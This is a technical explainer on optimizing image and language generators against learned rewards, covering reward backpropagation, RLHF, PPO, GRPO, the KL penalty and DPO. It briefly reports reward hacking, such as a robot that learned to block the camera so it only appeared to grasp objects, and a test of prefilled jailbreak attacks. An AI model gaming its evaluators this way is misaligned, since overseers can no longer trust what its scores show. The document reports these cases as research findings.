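$$\frac{dx_{i-1}}{d\theta}=J_i\,\frac{dx_i}{d\theta}-h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta},\qquad J_i=I-h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial x_i}$$

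$J_i$ is a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the image before the step changes the image after it. The starting noise doesn't depend on $\theta$, so applying the rule $N$ times gives

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta}=-\nabla r(x_0)^{\top}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i\,J_1J_2\cdots J_{i-1}\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta}$$

Computing this sum requires the network's intermediate values, called activations, from every step. Ordinary flow-model training runs the network once per example, but here it runs 25 or 50 times, and storing all those activations is infeasible for large current models.

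The product of Jacobians causes a separate problem. With 50 steps, the term for the earliest step contains 49 Jacobians. If each one scaled the gradient by 1.2, together they would scale it by about 7,600, and if each scaled it by 0.8, they would scale it by about 0.00002. Wu, Hao and colleagues measured the gradient while training different numbers of steps and found that it grew rapidly from about 15 steps on (*Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2024).

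### Training only the late steps

The first methods, from 2023, avoided both problems by training only the end of the sampling process. Xu and colleagues used their reward model to score one-step predictions of the final image throughout a 40-step run. Up to step 15, every prediction scored low. Good images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. Their algorithm, ReFL, therefore runs the sampler without gradients to a random point between steps 30 and 40, takes one step with gradients, predicts the final image and scores the prediction. They also kept training on ordinary image-text pairs to prevent the generator from overfitting to the reward.

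Clark and colleagues showed that their method, DRaFT, could backpropagate through all 50 steps. To save memory, they used gradient checkpointing, which stores only the input to each step and recomputes the activations during the backward pass. They also saved memory with LoRA, which freezes the generator's weight matrices and trains a small addition to each, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that a layer computes $W_0x+BAx$. Because everything the generator learned from the reward was in the added matrices, the researchers could afterwards scale the effect up or down, or mix the effects of two rewards, without more training.

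They then found that DRaFT-$K$, which backpropagates through only the last $K$ steps, gave the best reward for the computing used when $K=1$. Xu and colleagues had reported that training on the last step alone was very unstable, and the discrepancy has no settled explanation.

DRaFT-LV makes better use of that last step. It makes several copies of the finished image, adds a little fresh noise to each, removes the noise while tracking gradients, and sums the gradients. Using two copies added about 10% to the compute and made training about twice as efficient as plain DRaFT-1. With enough training, the generators collapsed to producing very similar high-scoring images, an early case of reward hacking when backpropagating through a learned reward.

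AlignProp, which Prabhudesai and colleagues also published in 2023, is a middle option. It trains a random selection of steps, about half of them on average, and chooses late ones more often. This reaches the early steps but requires considerable memory.

### Reaching the early steps

The early steps matter because they largely determine the layout of a picture, while the late ones fill in detail. To demonstrate this, Wu and colleagues used a hand-designed reward for left-right symmetry, which a model can't achieve by correcting a lopsided composition in the last few steps. The reward is based on the difference between an image and its mirror image, so it requires no human judgments.

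Their method, DRTune, blocks the gradient at the network's input. The network still receives $x_i$, but the backward pass treats it as a constant. In the flow model above, every Jacobian then becomes the identity, and the sum reduces to

$$\frac{dx_0}{d\theta}\approx-\sum_{i\in A}h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta}$$

The terms no longer depend on one another, so DRTune can compute them for a few evenly spaced steps, the set $A$, and skip the rest. Wu and colleagues trained 5 of the 50 steps. They gave each method two hours on four graphics cards with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. DRTune reduced the asymmetry measure to 0.06, while ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp all stayed above 0.72. The advantage was much smaller on rewards trained on human preferences. DRTune scored 40.6 on one, against 39.4 for the best version of ReFL, and tied on another. AlignProp also completed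 fewer updates in the two hours because each one took longer.

Blocking the gradient leaves out how early steps affect the velocities of later ones. For example, take an "image" that is a single number $x$, with velocity $v_\theta(x)=\theta x$. Starting at $x=1$ and taking two steps of 0.5 gives $(1-\theta/2)^2$, whose true derivative is $-(1-\theta/2)$. At $\theta=1$, the true derivative is −0.5 and the blocked version is −0.75, which is too large but has the right sign. At $\theta=3$, the true derivative is 0.5 and the blocked version is −0.25, so training would move $\theta$ in the wrong direction. DRTune's results suggest that the blocked gradient is usually good enough for real image models, though this isn't guaranteed.

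Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, keep part of the missing effect. Their method first generates an image normally, without gradients. It then picks two random points on the path, at noise levels $k$ and $j$ with $k>j$, and replaces the whole path with two leaps, from $k$ to $j$ and from $j$ to the finished image at 0. Each leap uses a single velocity, so its landing point $\hat{x}_j$ is only an estimate of the real $x_j$. The method corrects the estimate with what Liang and colleagues call a latent connector:

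$$x_j=\hat{x}_j+\text{sg}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)$$

Here sg, for "stop gradient", marks a quantity that the backward pass treats as a constant. If the estimate is 0.7 and the real value is 0.6, the connector adds a constant −0.1. The value is then correct, and the gradient is the estimate's. A connector at the end of the path lets the reward model score the actual generated image instead of a guess. Write $a_j$ and $a_k$ for the direct effect of the parameters on the velocity at each of the two points, and $D_j$ for the effect of a small change in $x_j$ on the velocity there. The gradient then has three terms:

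$$\frac{dx_0}{d\theta}=-j\,a_j-(k-j)\,a_k+\alpha\,j\,(k-j)\,D_j\,a_k$$

The last term, the nested gradient, carries the effect of the earlier point on the later velocity. In the one-number example at $\theta=1$, with $\alpha=1$, the terms are −0.25, −0.5 and 0.25, which add up to the true gradient of −0.5. The nested gradient is the term that can grow too large, so LeapAlign shrinks it by setting $\alpha$ below 1, and $\alpha=0.3$ works best. The method also gives more weight to pairs of leaps that land close to the real path, and it stops trying to raise an image's reward once that reward passes a threshold.

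Liang and colleagues trained Flux, a large open flow model, on a human-preference reward and tested it with GenEval, which uses automatic rules to check whether a picture has the requested objects, colors and positions. Their method raised Flux's score from 65.4% to 74.2%, compared with 71.0% for DRTune and 72.3% for MixGRPO, an RL method trained with the same reward, prompts and number of iterations. MixGRPO was better at producing the right number of objects, scoring 80.0% against 72.5%.

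The nested gradient contributed little. On the reward used for training, LeapAlign scored 0.409 with the nested gradient and 0.406 without it, while DRTune scored 0.388. Most of the improvement over DRTune therefore came from the other changes, such as scoring the real image.

### Four choices behind the methods

Each of these methods changed several things at once, so it was hard to tell which changes helped. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a common framework called FlowBP. It generates an image without gradients, stores the path, and then builds another path that takes fewer resources to backpropagate through. Building that path involves four choices.

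The first is whether the reward model scores the generated image or a one-step guess at it. These guesses tend not to look like finished images, which makes the reward less reliable. When Wang and colleagues changed only this choice in ReFL and DRTune, scoring the generated image instead, both methods improved on all five automatic measures.

The active set consists of the steps whose velocities the computer recalculates with gradients. Memory use grows with the size of this set, not with the length of the path.

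Each active velocity also needs a weight, equal to the range of noise levels it covers. With 25 equal steps, each normal step has a weight of 0.04. A leap from noise level 0.8 to 0.4 gives one velocity a weight of 0.4, as if the path were straight for ten steps. If the velocity at noise level $\sigma$ were $\sigma^2$, the leap would cover a distance of 0.256, but the true distance is 0.149. Wang and colleagues saw the reward collapse during LeapAlign training when the leaps landed far from the real image.

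The last choice, called bridge coupling, is whether gradient passes between steps, and how strongly. DRTune allows none, LeapAlign allows one link scaled by $\alpha$, and full backpropagation would keep every link.

| Method | Image that the reward model scores | Active steps | Weights | Gradient between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | One-step guess | One random late step | Remaining distance | None |
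| DRaFT-LV | Guess from the last step | The last step | Remaining distance | None |
| DRTune | One-step guess | Several, evenly spaced | Normal steps, then remaining distance | None |
| LeapAlign | Generated image | Two random steps | Length of each leap | One link, reduced |
| FlowBP-Sparse | Generated image | Several random steps | Normal steps | None |
| FlowBP-Bridge | Generated image | Several, on both sides of a split | Normal steps | One link, reduced |
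| FlowBP-Lagrange | Generated image | A few in each leap | From a fitted curve | One link, reduced |

The last three rows are new methods. FlowBP-Sparse replays every stored step and recalculates only the active ones, so it ends exactly at the generated image and needs no connector. FlowBP-Bridge adds one link between the two halves of the path. FlowBP-Lagrange keeps LeapAlign's two leaps but fits a curve through several velocities in each. With three evenly spaced velocities, the weights are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 of the leap, which gives the correct 0.149 in the example above.

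Wang and colleagues trained three image models on HPSv2.1, a reward model fitted to human choices. They scored the results with HPSv2.1 and four other models, including PickScore, another preference model.

| Image model | Score | Before training | ReFL | LeapAlign | Best FlowBP method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | HPSv2.1 | 0.288 | 0.387 | 0.392 | 0.400 (Lagrange) |
| | PickScore | 22.50 | 23.40 | 23.31 | 23.50 (Lagrange) |
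| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 0.302 | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.413 (Lagrange) |
| | PickScore | 22.59 | 23.69 | 23.62 | 23.80 (Bridge) |
| FLUX.2-Klein-base | HPSv2.1 | 0.287 | 0.427 | 0.425 | 0.439 (Bridge) |
| | PickScore | 22.32 | 23.60 | 23.49 | 23.84 (Sparse) |

In 14 of the 15 combinations of image model and measure, the best score came from one of the three new methods, though not always the same one. Taking the best of three slightly overstates their advantage. ReFL, the oldest method in the table, achieved between 82% and 92% of the largest gain in HPSv2.1. It also beat LeapAlign on PickScore, which neither had trained on, for all three image models. The refinements improve results, but by much less than using the reward's gradient at all.

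The GenEval results also complicate the argument for training early steps. On FLUX.1-dev, FlowBP-Lagrange raised the score from 63.3% to 69.9%. DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step, reached 68.3%, ahead of LeapAlign at 67.4% and DRTune at 66.8%. Liang and colleagues had trained on GenEval-style prompts, while Wang and colleagues used general prompts. Early steps may therefore matter most when the training prompts are about layout.

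### Getting a gradient through a token

In text generation, sampling a token blocks the gradient. The usual workaround is to replace the sampled token with a smooth mixture of tokens during training.

Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to "good", "fine" and "bad". One way to sample a token is to add random noise to the logarithm of each probability and pick the token with the largest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its own probability. For example, if the noise is 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3, the totals are −0.49, −0.20 and −1.91, so the model outputs "fine".

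Taking the largest total has no useful derivative. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces it with weights that vary smoothly. With $\ell_i$ for the log-probability of token $i$, $g_i$ for its noise and $\tau$ for a temperature,

$$\tilde{y}_i=\frac{\exp((\ell_i+g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp((\ell_j+g_j)/\tau)}$$

| | "good" | "fine" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Weight at $\tau=1$ | 0.388 | 0.518 | 0.094 |
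| Weight at $\tau=0.5$ | 0.352 | 0.627 | 0.021 |
| Weight at $\tau=0.1$ | 0.053 | 0.947 | 0.000 |

Lowering the temperature brings the mixture closer to a single token, which is what the model will output in use, but it also makes the gradients more erratic.

A reward model for text first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Let the embeddings be (1, 0) for "good", (0, 1) for "fine" and (−1, 0) for "bad". The mixture at $\tau=1$ has the embedding (0.29, 0.52), which is 0.56 from the nearest word, "fine". The reward model was trained only on real words, so its score and slope there may be unreliable.

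The straight-through estimator keeps the real token for scoring and uses the mixture only for the gradient:

$$y=y_{\text{hard}}+\tilde{y}-\text{sg}(\tilde{y})$$

This is the same device as LeapAlign's connector. The last two terms cancel in value, so the reward model receives "fine". Suppose its score at that point rises by 1 for each unit of the first coordinate. Passing that slope back through the mixture at $\tau=1$ gives derivatives of 0.27 for the log-probability of "good", −0.15 for "fine" and −0.12 for "bad". Training would therefore make "good" more likely even though the model never sampled it, and a single score can't provide that kind of information. However, this method applies the slope at (0, 1) to a mixture at (0.29, 0.52), so the update is wrong if the slope differs between the two points.

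### Training language models this way

In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) compared this approach with RL on the task of continuing the opening of a movie review in a positive tone. Nel trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, for 250 steps, with continuations of at most 64 tokens. The reward model had the same architecture and vocabulary and had been trained on 5,000 reviews labeled for sentiment.

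| Method | Average reward on test reviews |
|---|---|
| GRADE with the straight-through estimator | 0.763 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 |
| GRADE with mixtures only | 0.590 |
| PPO, a widely used RL algorithm for language models | 0.510 |

The straight-through version also had the steadiest gradients, with a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with 0.050 for REINFORCE. The version that fed mixtures to the reward model had unstable gradients and did worse than REINFORCE.

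This small test is weak evidence about training a general assistant. Sentiment is easy to judge from a few words, and 64 tokens is a short chain to backpropagate through. The final scores came from the same kind of learned sentiment reward that the models were trained to raise, not from readers. GRADE's straight-through version also moved much further from the original model than the RL versions did under the same KL penalty, so some of its lead may come from straying further from normal text rather than from using each step better. PPO scored below the much simpler REINFORCE, so it might have done better with other settings.

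Diffusion language models seem better suited to this approach because they work on a whole text at once. They start with every position masked and fill in a few tokens at each step. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* applies the Gumbel-softmax relaxation to similar models of DNA and proteins. It backpropagates the reward through the entire generation process and uses a KL penalty to keep the sequences natural.

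*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward's gradient to guide the model as it generates text, without changing its parameters. Before each step fills in tokens, the method, EntRGi, adjusts the model's predictions for the masked positions in the direction that raises the reward. At each position, it blends the real token with a mixture, which is an average of the possible tokens weighted by the model's probabilities. The real token's share of the blend depends on the model's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the prediction divided by the largest possible entropy. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that share is 94%. When the model is nearly certain, the mixture is already close to a real token, so the method can use it safely.

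Tejaswi and colleagues tested the method on Dream-7B, generating four answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. On one set of prompts, at the higher of two sampling temperatures, the average best reward was 2.99 without guidance, 3.62 with the straight-through estimator, 3.95 with mixtures alone and 3.91 with EntRGi. Scores from a separate judge, which the guidance did not optimize for, differed much less, at 4.15 without guidance and between 4.22 and 4.25 with each of the three methods. That judge's scores collapsed when the method took more than four gradient steps at a time. The method also helped LLaDA-8B, even though its vocabulary only about half matched that of the reward models and tokens missing from the reward model received no gradient.

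Training models on the guided answers raised the average reward on one dataset by up to 0.90 more than a standard RL method did in the same number of steps. Because of the extra backward passes, though, it was faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings.

### Using gradients to suggest words

A reward gradient can also guide ordinary language models, which write from left to right. An earlier method, SEA, adjusted the model's token scores directly and often produced incoherent text. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that intervenes only where the model is uncertain about the next token. There, it uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which token would raise the reward most, inserts that token, and lets the language model continue. It repeats this a few times and keeps the continuation that the reward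 model scores highest.

This division of labor suits text because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a word is a large change. Lin and Zhang found the gradient's suggestions noisy. When they sampled tokens in proportion to the gradient's estimates instead of always taking the top one, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 95% to 89%.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B received harmful requests in which the attacker had already written a compliant opening for the model's answer. The attack succeeded 54.0% of the time on the plain model, 34.3% when the reward model picked the best of 64 complete answers, and 26.2% with gradient guidance. Removing the gradient's suggestions but keeping the rest of the method raised the rate to 38.0%, so the gradient accounted for much of the reduction. The guided model refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for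 best-of-64 selection and 6.0% for the plain model. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, guidance lowered the attack's success rate only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

### Rewards without a usable gradient

Many goals have no useful gradient. A program either passes a test or fails it, and most small changes to the program don't change the result, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The size of a JPEG file has the same problem, because JPEG compression rounds the numbers that describe an image. Both 3.2 and 3.3 become 3, so the file size stays the same until a number crosses a rounding boundary. We also can't compute a gradient through a person's verdict or the score of a commercial model whose weights are private.

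When an objective isn't differentiable, engineers can sometimes substitute one that is. To make images easier to compress, Wu and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG and trained the generator to reduce the difference between each image and its compressed copy. Images that change little when compressed tend to make small files, but the substitute doesn't measure file size directly. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict whether tests would pass, as described earlier, and used the gradient of the prediction. Liang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for image models but leave it to future work. Reinforcement learning needs no substitute because it can use the test result or file size directly.

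## The case for learned rewards optimized by reinforcement learning

A person watching a simulated robot can tell at a glance whether it has done a backflip. Hardly anyone could demonstrate the move by steering the robot's joints, and it is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed a method for such tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained a reward model on people's choices between short video clips, then used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a policy to earn higher scores from that model. DeepMind (2017), whose researchers worked on the method with OpenAI, argued that it also avoids the harmful behavior that can result when a hand-written goal is even slightly wrong.

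RL suits learned rewards because it needs only a number from the reward model. For a robot trained in a physics simulator, backpropagation would require gradients through both the simulator and the reward model. With RL, neither has to be differentiable. Engineers can also replace the reward model with another source of scores, such as a language model grading against a written rubric, and keep the rest of the training code.

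### From choices to scores

Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips more consistently than they grade them. To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If outputs $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

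If two outputs have equal scores, people are predicted to prefer each one 50% of the time. They are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring output 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 88% if the gap is 2. The difference between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

The loss is $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If $A$'s reward is 1 higher than $B$'s, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose $A$ and 1.31 when the person chose $B$. Each choice of $A$ pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.27, and each choice of $B$ pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. If people choose $A$ 73% of the time, the pushes balance and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore reflects how reliably people prefer $A$ rather than how much better they think it is, so a trivial flaw can produce a large gap if everyone notices it.

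People make some mistakes even on obvious comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under this assumption, the predicted chance that a person prefers the option with the higher reward is 71% when the rewards differ by 1, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the difference.

### Training a robot on 700 comparisons

Three processes ran at once. An RL algorithm trained the policy on the reward model's current scores. A program picked pairs of clips from the policy's behavior and showed them to a person. The reward model kept training on the person's choices so far.

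Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person could pick a clip, declare a tie or answer "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the last kind of answer. The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the choices, and the policy received their average score. To decide what to ask, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most. (In some tasks, picking pairs at random worked better.)

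The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. These already had reward functions, which the researchers hid from the policy and used only to measure success. Contractors who didn't know how the algorithm worked made most of the comparisons, spending three to five seconds on each. The experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

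With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched RL on the true reward in all the robotics tasks, though training was less stable. In most tasks, human choices were only slightly less effective than those of a synthetic judge that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The Atari games were harder. Policies trained on 5,500 human comparisons learned to play most of them, but the one for Q\*bert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each task had only one run with human judges, so small differences mean little.

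The timing of the feedback also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model was trained only on the behavior of an untrained policy and captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting comparisons throughout training let people judge new behavior as it appeared.

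### When the learned reward beat the original

With 1,400 choices from the synthetic judge, the policies for the robotics tasks did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. The judge's choices were based only on the true reward, so the improvement must have come from the form of the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model rewarded behavior that usually comes before a true reward, which would give the policy useful feedback earlier.

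People sometimes added information of their own. For a walking robot called Ant, the instructions told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their choices worked much better than the synthetic judge's. The original reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, a policy that acts at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom gets a reward to learn from. The contractors favored any progress toward passing, and the resulting policy beat one trained on the game's score with a similar RL algorithm. But a different RL algorithm did about as well using only the score, so part of this advantage came from comparing against a weaker algorithm.

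For the backflip there was no existing reward. The researchers made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot, a one-legged hopper, accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. It learned to flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. It can be written as

$$r=\omega\,(1+0.3\,h+0.1\,u+0.05\,b)$$

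where $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is height, $u$ measures how well the motors' effort matches the movement of the joints, and $b$ is backward speed. This reward also produced backflips, but OpenAI called them "a lot less elegant".

That verdict is weak evidence because it rests on two animations and the researchers supplied the feedback themselves. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues repeated the test with only 350 comparisons in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019). In eight seconds, the policy trained on the hand-written reward did two flips and the one trained on comparisons did one. Another policy, trained on 350 human ratings of how closely the robot's movements resembled a video of a backflip, also did two.

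The hand-written reward was therefore workable. The better argument for comparisons is that nobody had to work out which measurements make up a good backflip. Christiano and colleagues kept the same settings and used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro policy to stay level with the other cars.

However, the people judging the behavior must be able to see what happened. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

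### Turning scores into updates

The score-function gradient tells the policy how to respond to a score. RL algorithms usually write it as

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The advantage, $\hat A$, is how much better the result was than expected.

Consider again the language model that gives "good", "fine" and "bad" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose it samples "fine" and the finished text scores 1 more than expected. The gradient is 0.7 for the log-probability of "fine", −0.5 for "good" and −0.2 for "bad". A step of size 0.5 raises the probability of "fine" from 0.30 to 0.43. The update also makes "good" less likely, even though the model didn't sample it. In the earlier example, the reward model's gradient made "good" more likely. RL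 provides evidence that "good" is better only when the model samples it.

Because sampling is expensive, engineers want to use each batch of samples for several updates, but this can push the policy much too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to prevent this. It tracks the ratio $\rho$ between an action's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling, and maximizes the average of

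$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a positive advantage, this quantity stops growing once $\rho$ reaches 1.2, so the sample provides no gradient to raise the probability of "fine" above 0.36. With a negative advantage, it provides no gradient to lower the probability below 0.24. Because the objective takes the minimum, if the advantage is negative but other updates have raised the probability, the gradient remains and pushes it back down.

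On seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The second average is negative because the unclipped version did very badly on one task.

PPO also trains a value network to predict the expected reward, which it uses to compute the advantage. For language models, this network is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because the reward typically arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces the value network with a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is

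$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Adding 10 to all four scores doesn't change the advantages. This suits a Bradley-Terry reward model, because people compared answers to the same prompt, so the scores for different prompts have no common zero. If all the answers score the same, their advantages are all 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

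*DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO on a much larger general-purpose model.

### The KL penalty

A policy that only maximizes a learned reward can drift to outputs unlike any that people judged, where the scores may be wrong. The KL penalty charges it for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before RL:

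$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a model starts with two equally likely answers and $A$ scores 1 more than $B$. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives $A$ 73% of the time, which is as often as people prefer it. That share rises to 88% with $\beta=0.5$ and to over 99.99% with $\beta=0.1$. Without the penalty, the best policy never gives $B$, although about a quarter of people prefer it. The penalty preserves variety as well as keeping the policy close to the starting model.

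Some recent work on mathematics omits the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) dropped it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omitted it while checking answers with a rule-based program. Such a check remains as accurate when the policy writes in an unfamiliar way, so there is less reason to keep the policy close to its starting point than with a learned reward.

### From robots to image generators

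In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues treated image generation as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the policy sees the prompt and the noisy image $x_t$, and its action is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The reward comes only at the end. The probability of a finished image is impractical to compute, but the sampler draws each step from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, so

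$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\left(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}(x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta)$$

The difference $x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta$ is the random noise added at that step. The update shifts the network's prediction in the direction of that noise if the image scores well, and in the opposite direction if it scores badly.

This method, DDPO, could train an image generator directly on JPEG file size. When rewarded for smaller files, the generator removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left, and when rewarded for larger ones, it added fine noise and sharp edges. Black and colleagues also used a learned reward, an aesthetic score fitted to 176,000 human ratings, and the generator switched from realistic photographs to artistic drawings.

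Another reward used a vision-language model to describe each image and a program to compare the description with the prompt. The original generator never produced a dolphin riding a bike, so it would probably have learned nothing from training on that prompt alone. Training on many animals and activities together improved the images even for such prompts, and the improvement carried over to new ones, such as a duck taking an exam. Most of the images also became more cartoonish, though the reward didn't specify that style.

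Flow models need an extra modification. Apart from the starting noise, their sampling is deterministic, so a step has no useful probability and the policy has little to explore. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, added noise to each step together with a correction. In the notation used earlier, a step becomes

$$x_{i-1}=x_i-h_i\,v_\theta(x_i)+\frac{\sigma^2h_i}{2}\,\nabla\log p(x_i)+\sigma\sqrt{h_i}\,\epsilon$$

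The last term is the noise. The term before it offsets the noise by pulling the image toward more probable values, so the overall distribution stays the same. For example, if $x$ is a single number from a normal distribution with variance 1, then $\nabla\log p(x)=-x$. The pull reduces the variance by about $\sigma^2h_i$, and the noise adds the same amount back. The model can compute $\nabla\log p$ from its own velocity, so no new network is necessary.

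Liu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt and applied GRPO. They used 10 denoising steps during training instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast. The 10-step images were visibly worse, but GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better than others. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards and measured the results with 40 steps. The image quality column uses DeQA, an automatic measure on which the original model scored 4.07.

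| Training reward | Score before training | KL penalty | Score after training | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval's rules for objects, colors and positions | 63% | No | 95% | 2.77 |
| | | Yes | 95% | 4.01 |
| Accuracy of text inside the image | 59% | No | 93% | 3.66 |
| | | Yes | 92% | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | No | 23.41 | 4.16 |
| | | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 |

The two largest gains are strong evidence for RL but not for learned rewards, because they came from rule-based rewards. Only PickScore was trained on human choices. The GenEval model was also trained on the same kinds of prompts and rules as the test, so its 95% isn't comparable with the results of generators trained on preference rewards. It did generalize beyond its training prompts, though. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 90% on objects that hadn't appeared in training. After training on two to four objects, its accuracy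 at drawing five or six rose from 13% to 48%.

Removing the KL penalty damaged image quality with the rule-based rewards. With PickScore, removing it preserved quality but made images generated from different starting noise nearly identical. Keeping the penalty prevented both problems but required longer training.

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, applied much the same method to diffusion and flow models for images and video. They saw little difference without the KL penalty and left it out by default. But when they used HPSv2.1, the preference model described earlier, as the only reward, the images looked "oily" and FLUX's GenEval score fell from 65.9% to 56.1%. Adding a reward for matching the prompt raised the score to 68.7%.

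Xue and colleagues also compared RL with backpropagation. Training on HPSv2.1 raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score from 0.239 to 0.365 with DanceGRPO and 0.297 with DDPO, which both use RL, and to 0.357 with ReFL, which backpropagates the reward. ReFL did almost as well as DanceGRPO, so when the reward has a usable gradient, the case for RL rests more on practical matters, such as the large amount of memory that Xue and colleagues say ReFL needs for video. They also trained generators on a reward that was 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, and therefore had no useful gradient.

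*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in this research since mid-2025, including work on speech and 3D objects.

### Learning from choices without a reward model

Training a language model with reinforcement learning on a learned reward, as OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* did, requires a reward model, a policy and repeated sampling. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) learns from the same kind of human comparisons with one differentiable loss.

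Their method, DPO, starts from the best policy under the KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving that relation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is too expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Let $d_w$ be the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of the preferred answer, compared with the reference policy, and $d_l$ the same amount for the rejected answer. The loss is then

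$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w-d_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. With $\beta=1$, the difference is $\log 4$, so the policy implicitly predicts that people choose the preferred answer 80% of the time. The gradient is largest for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order.

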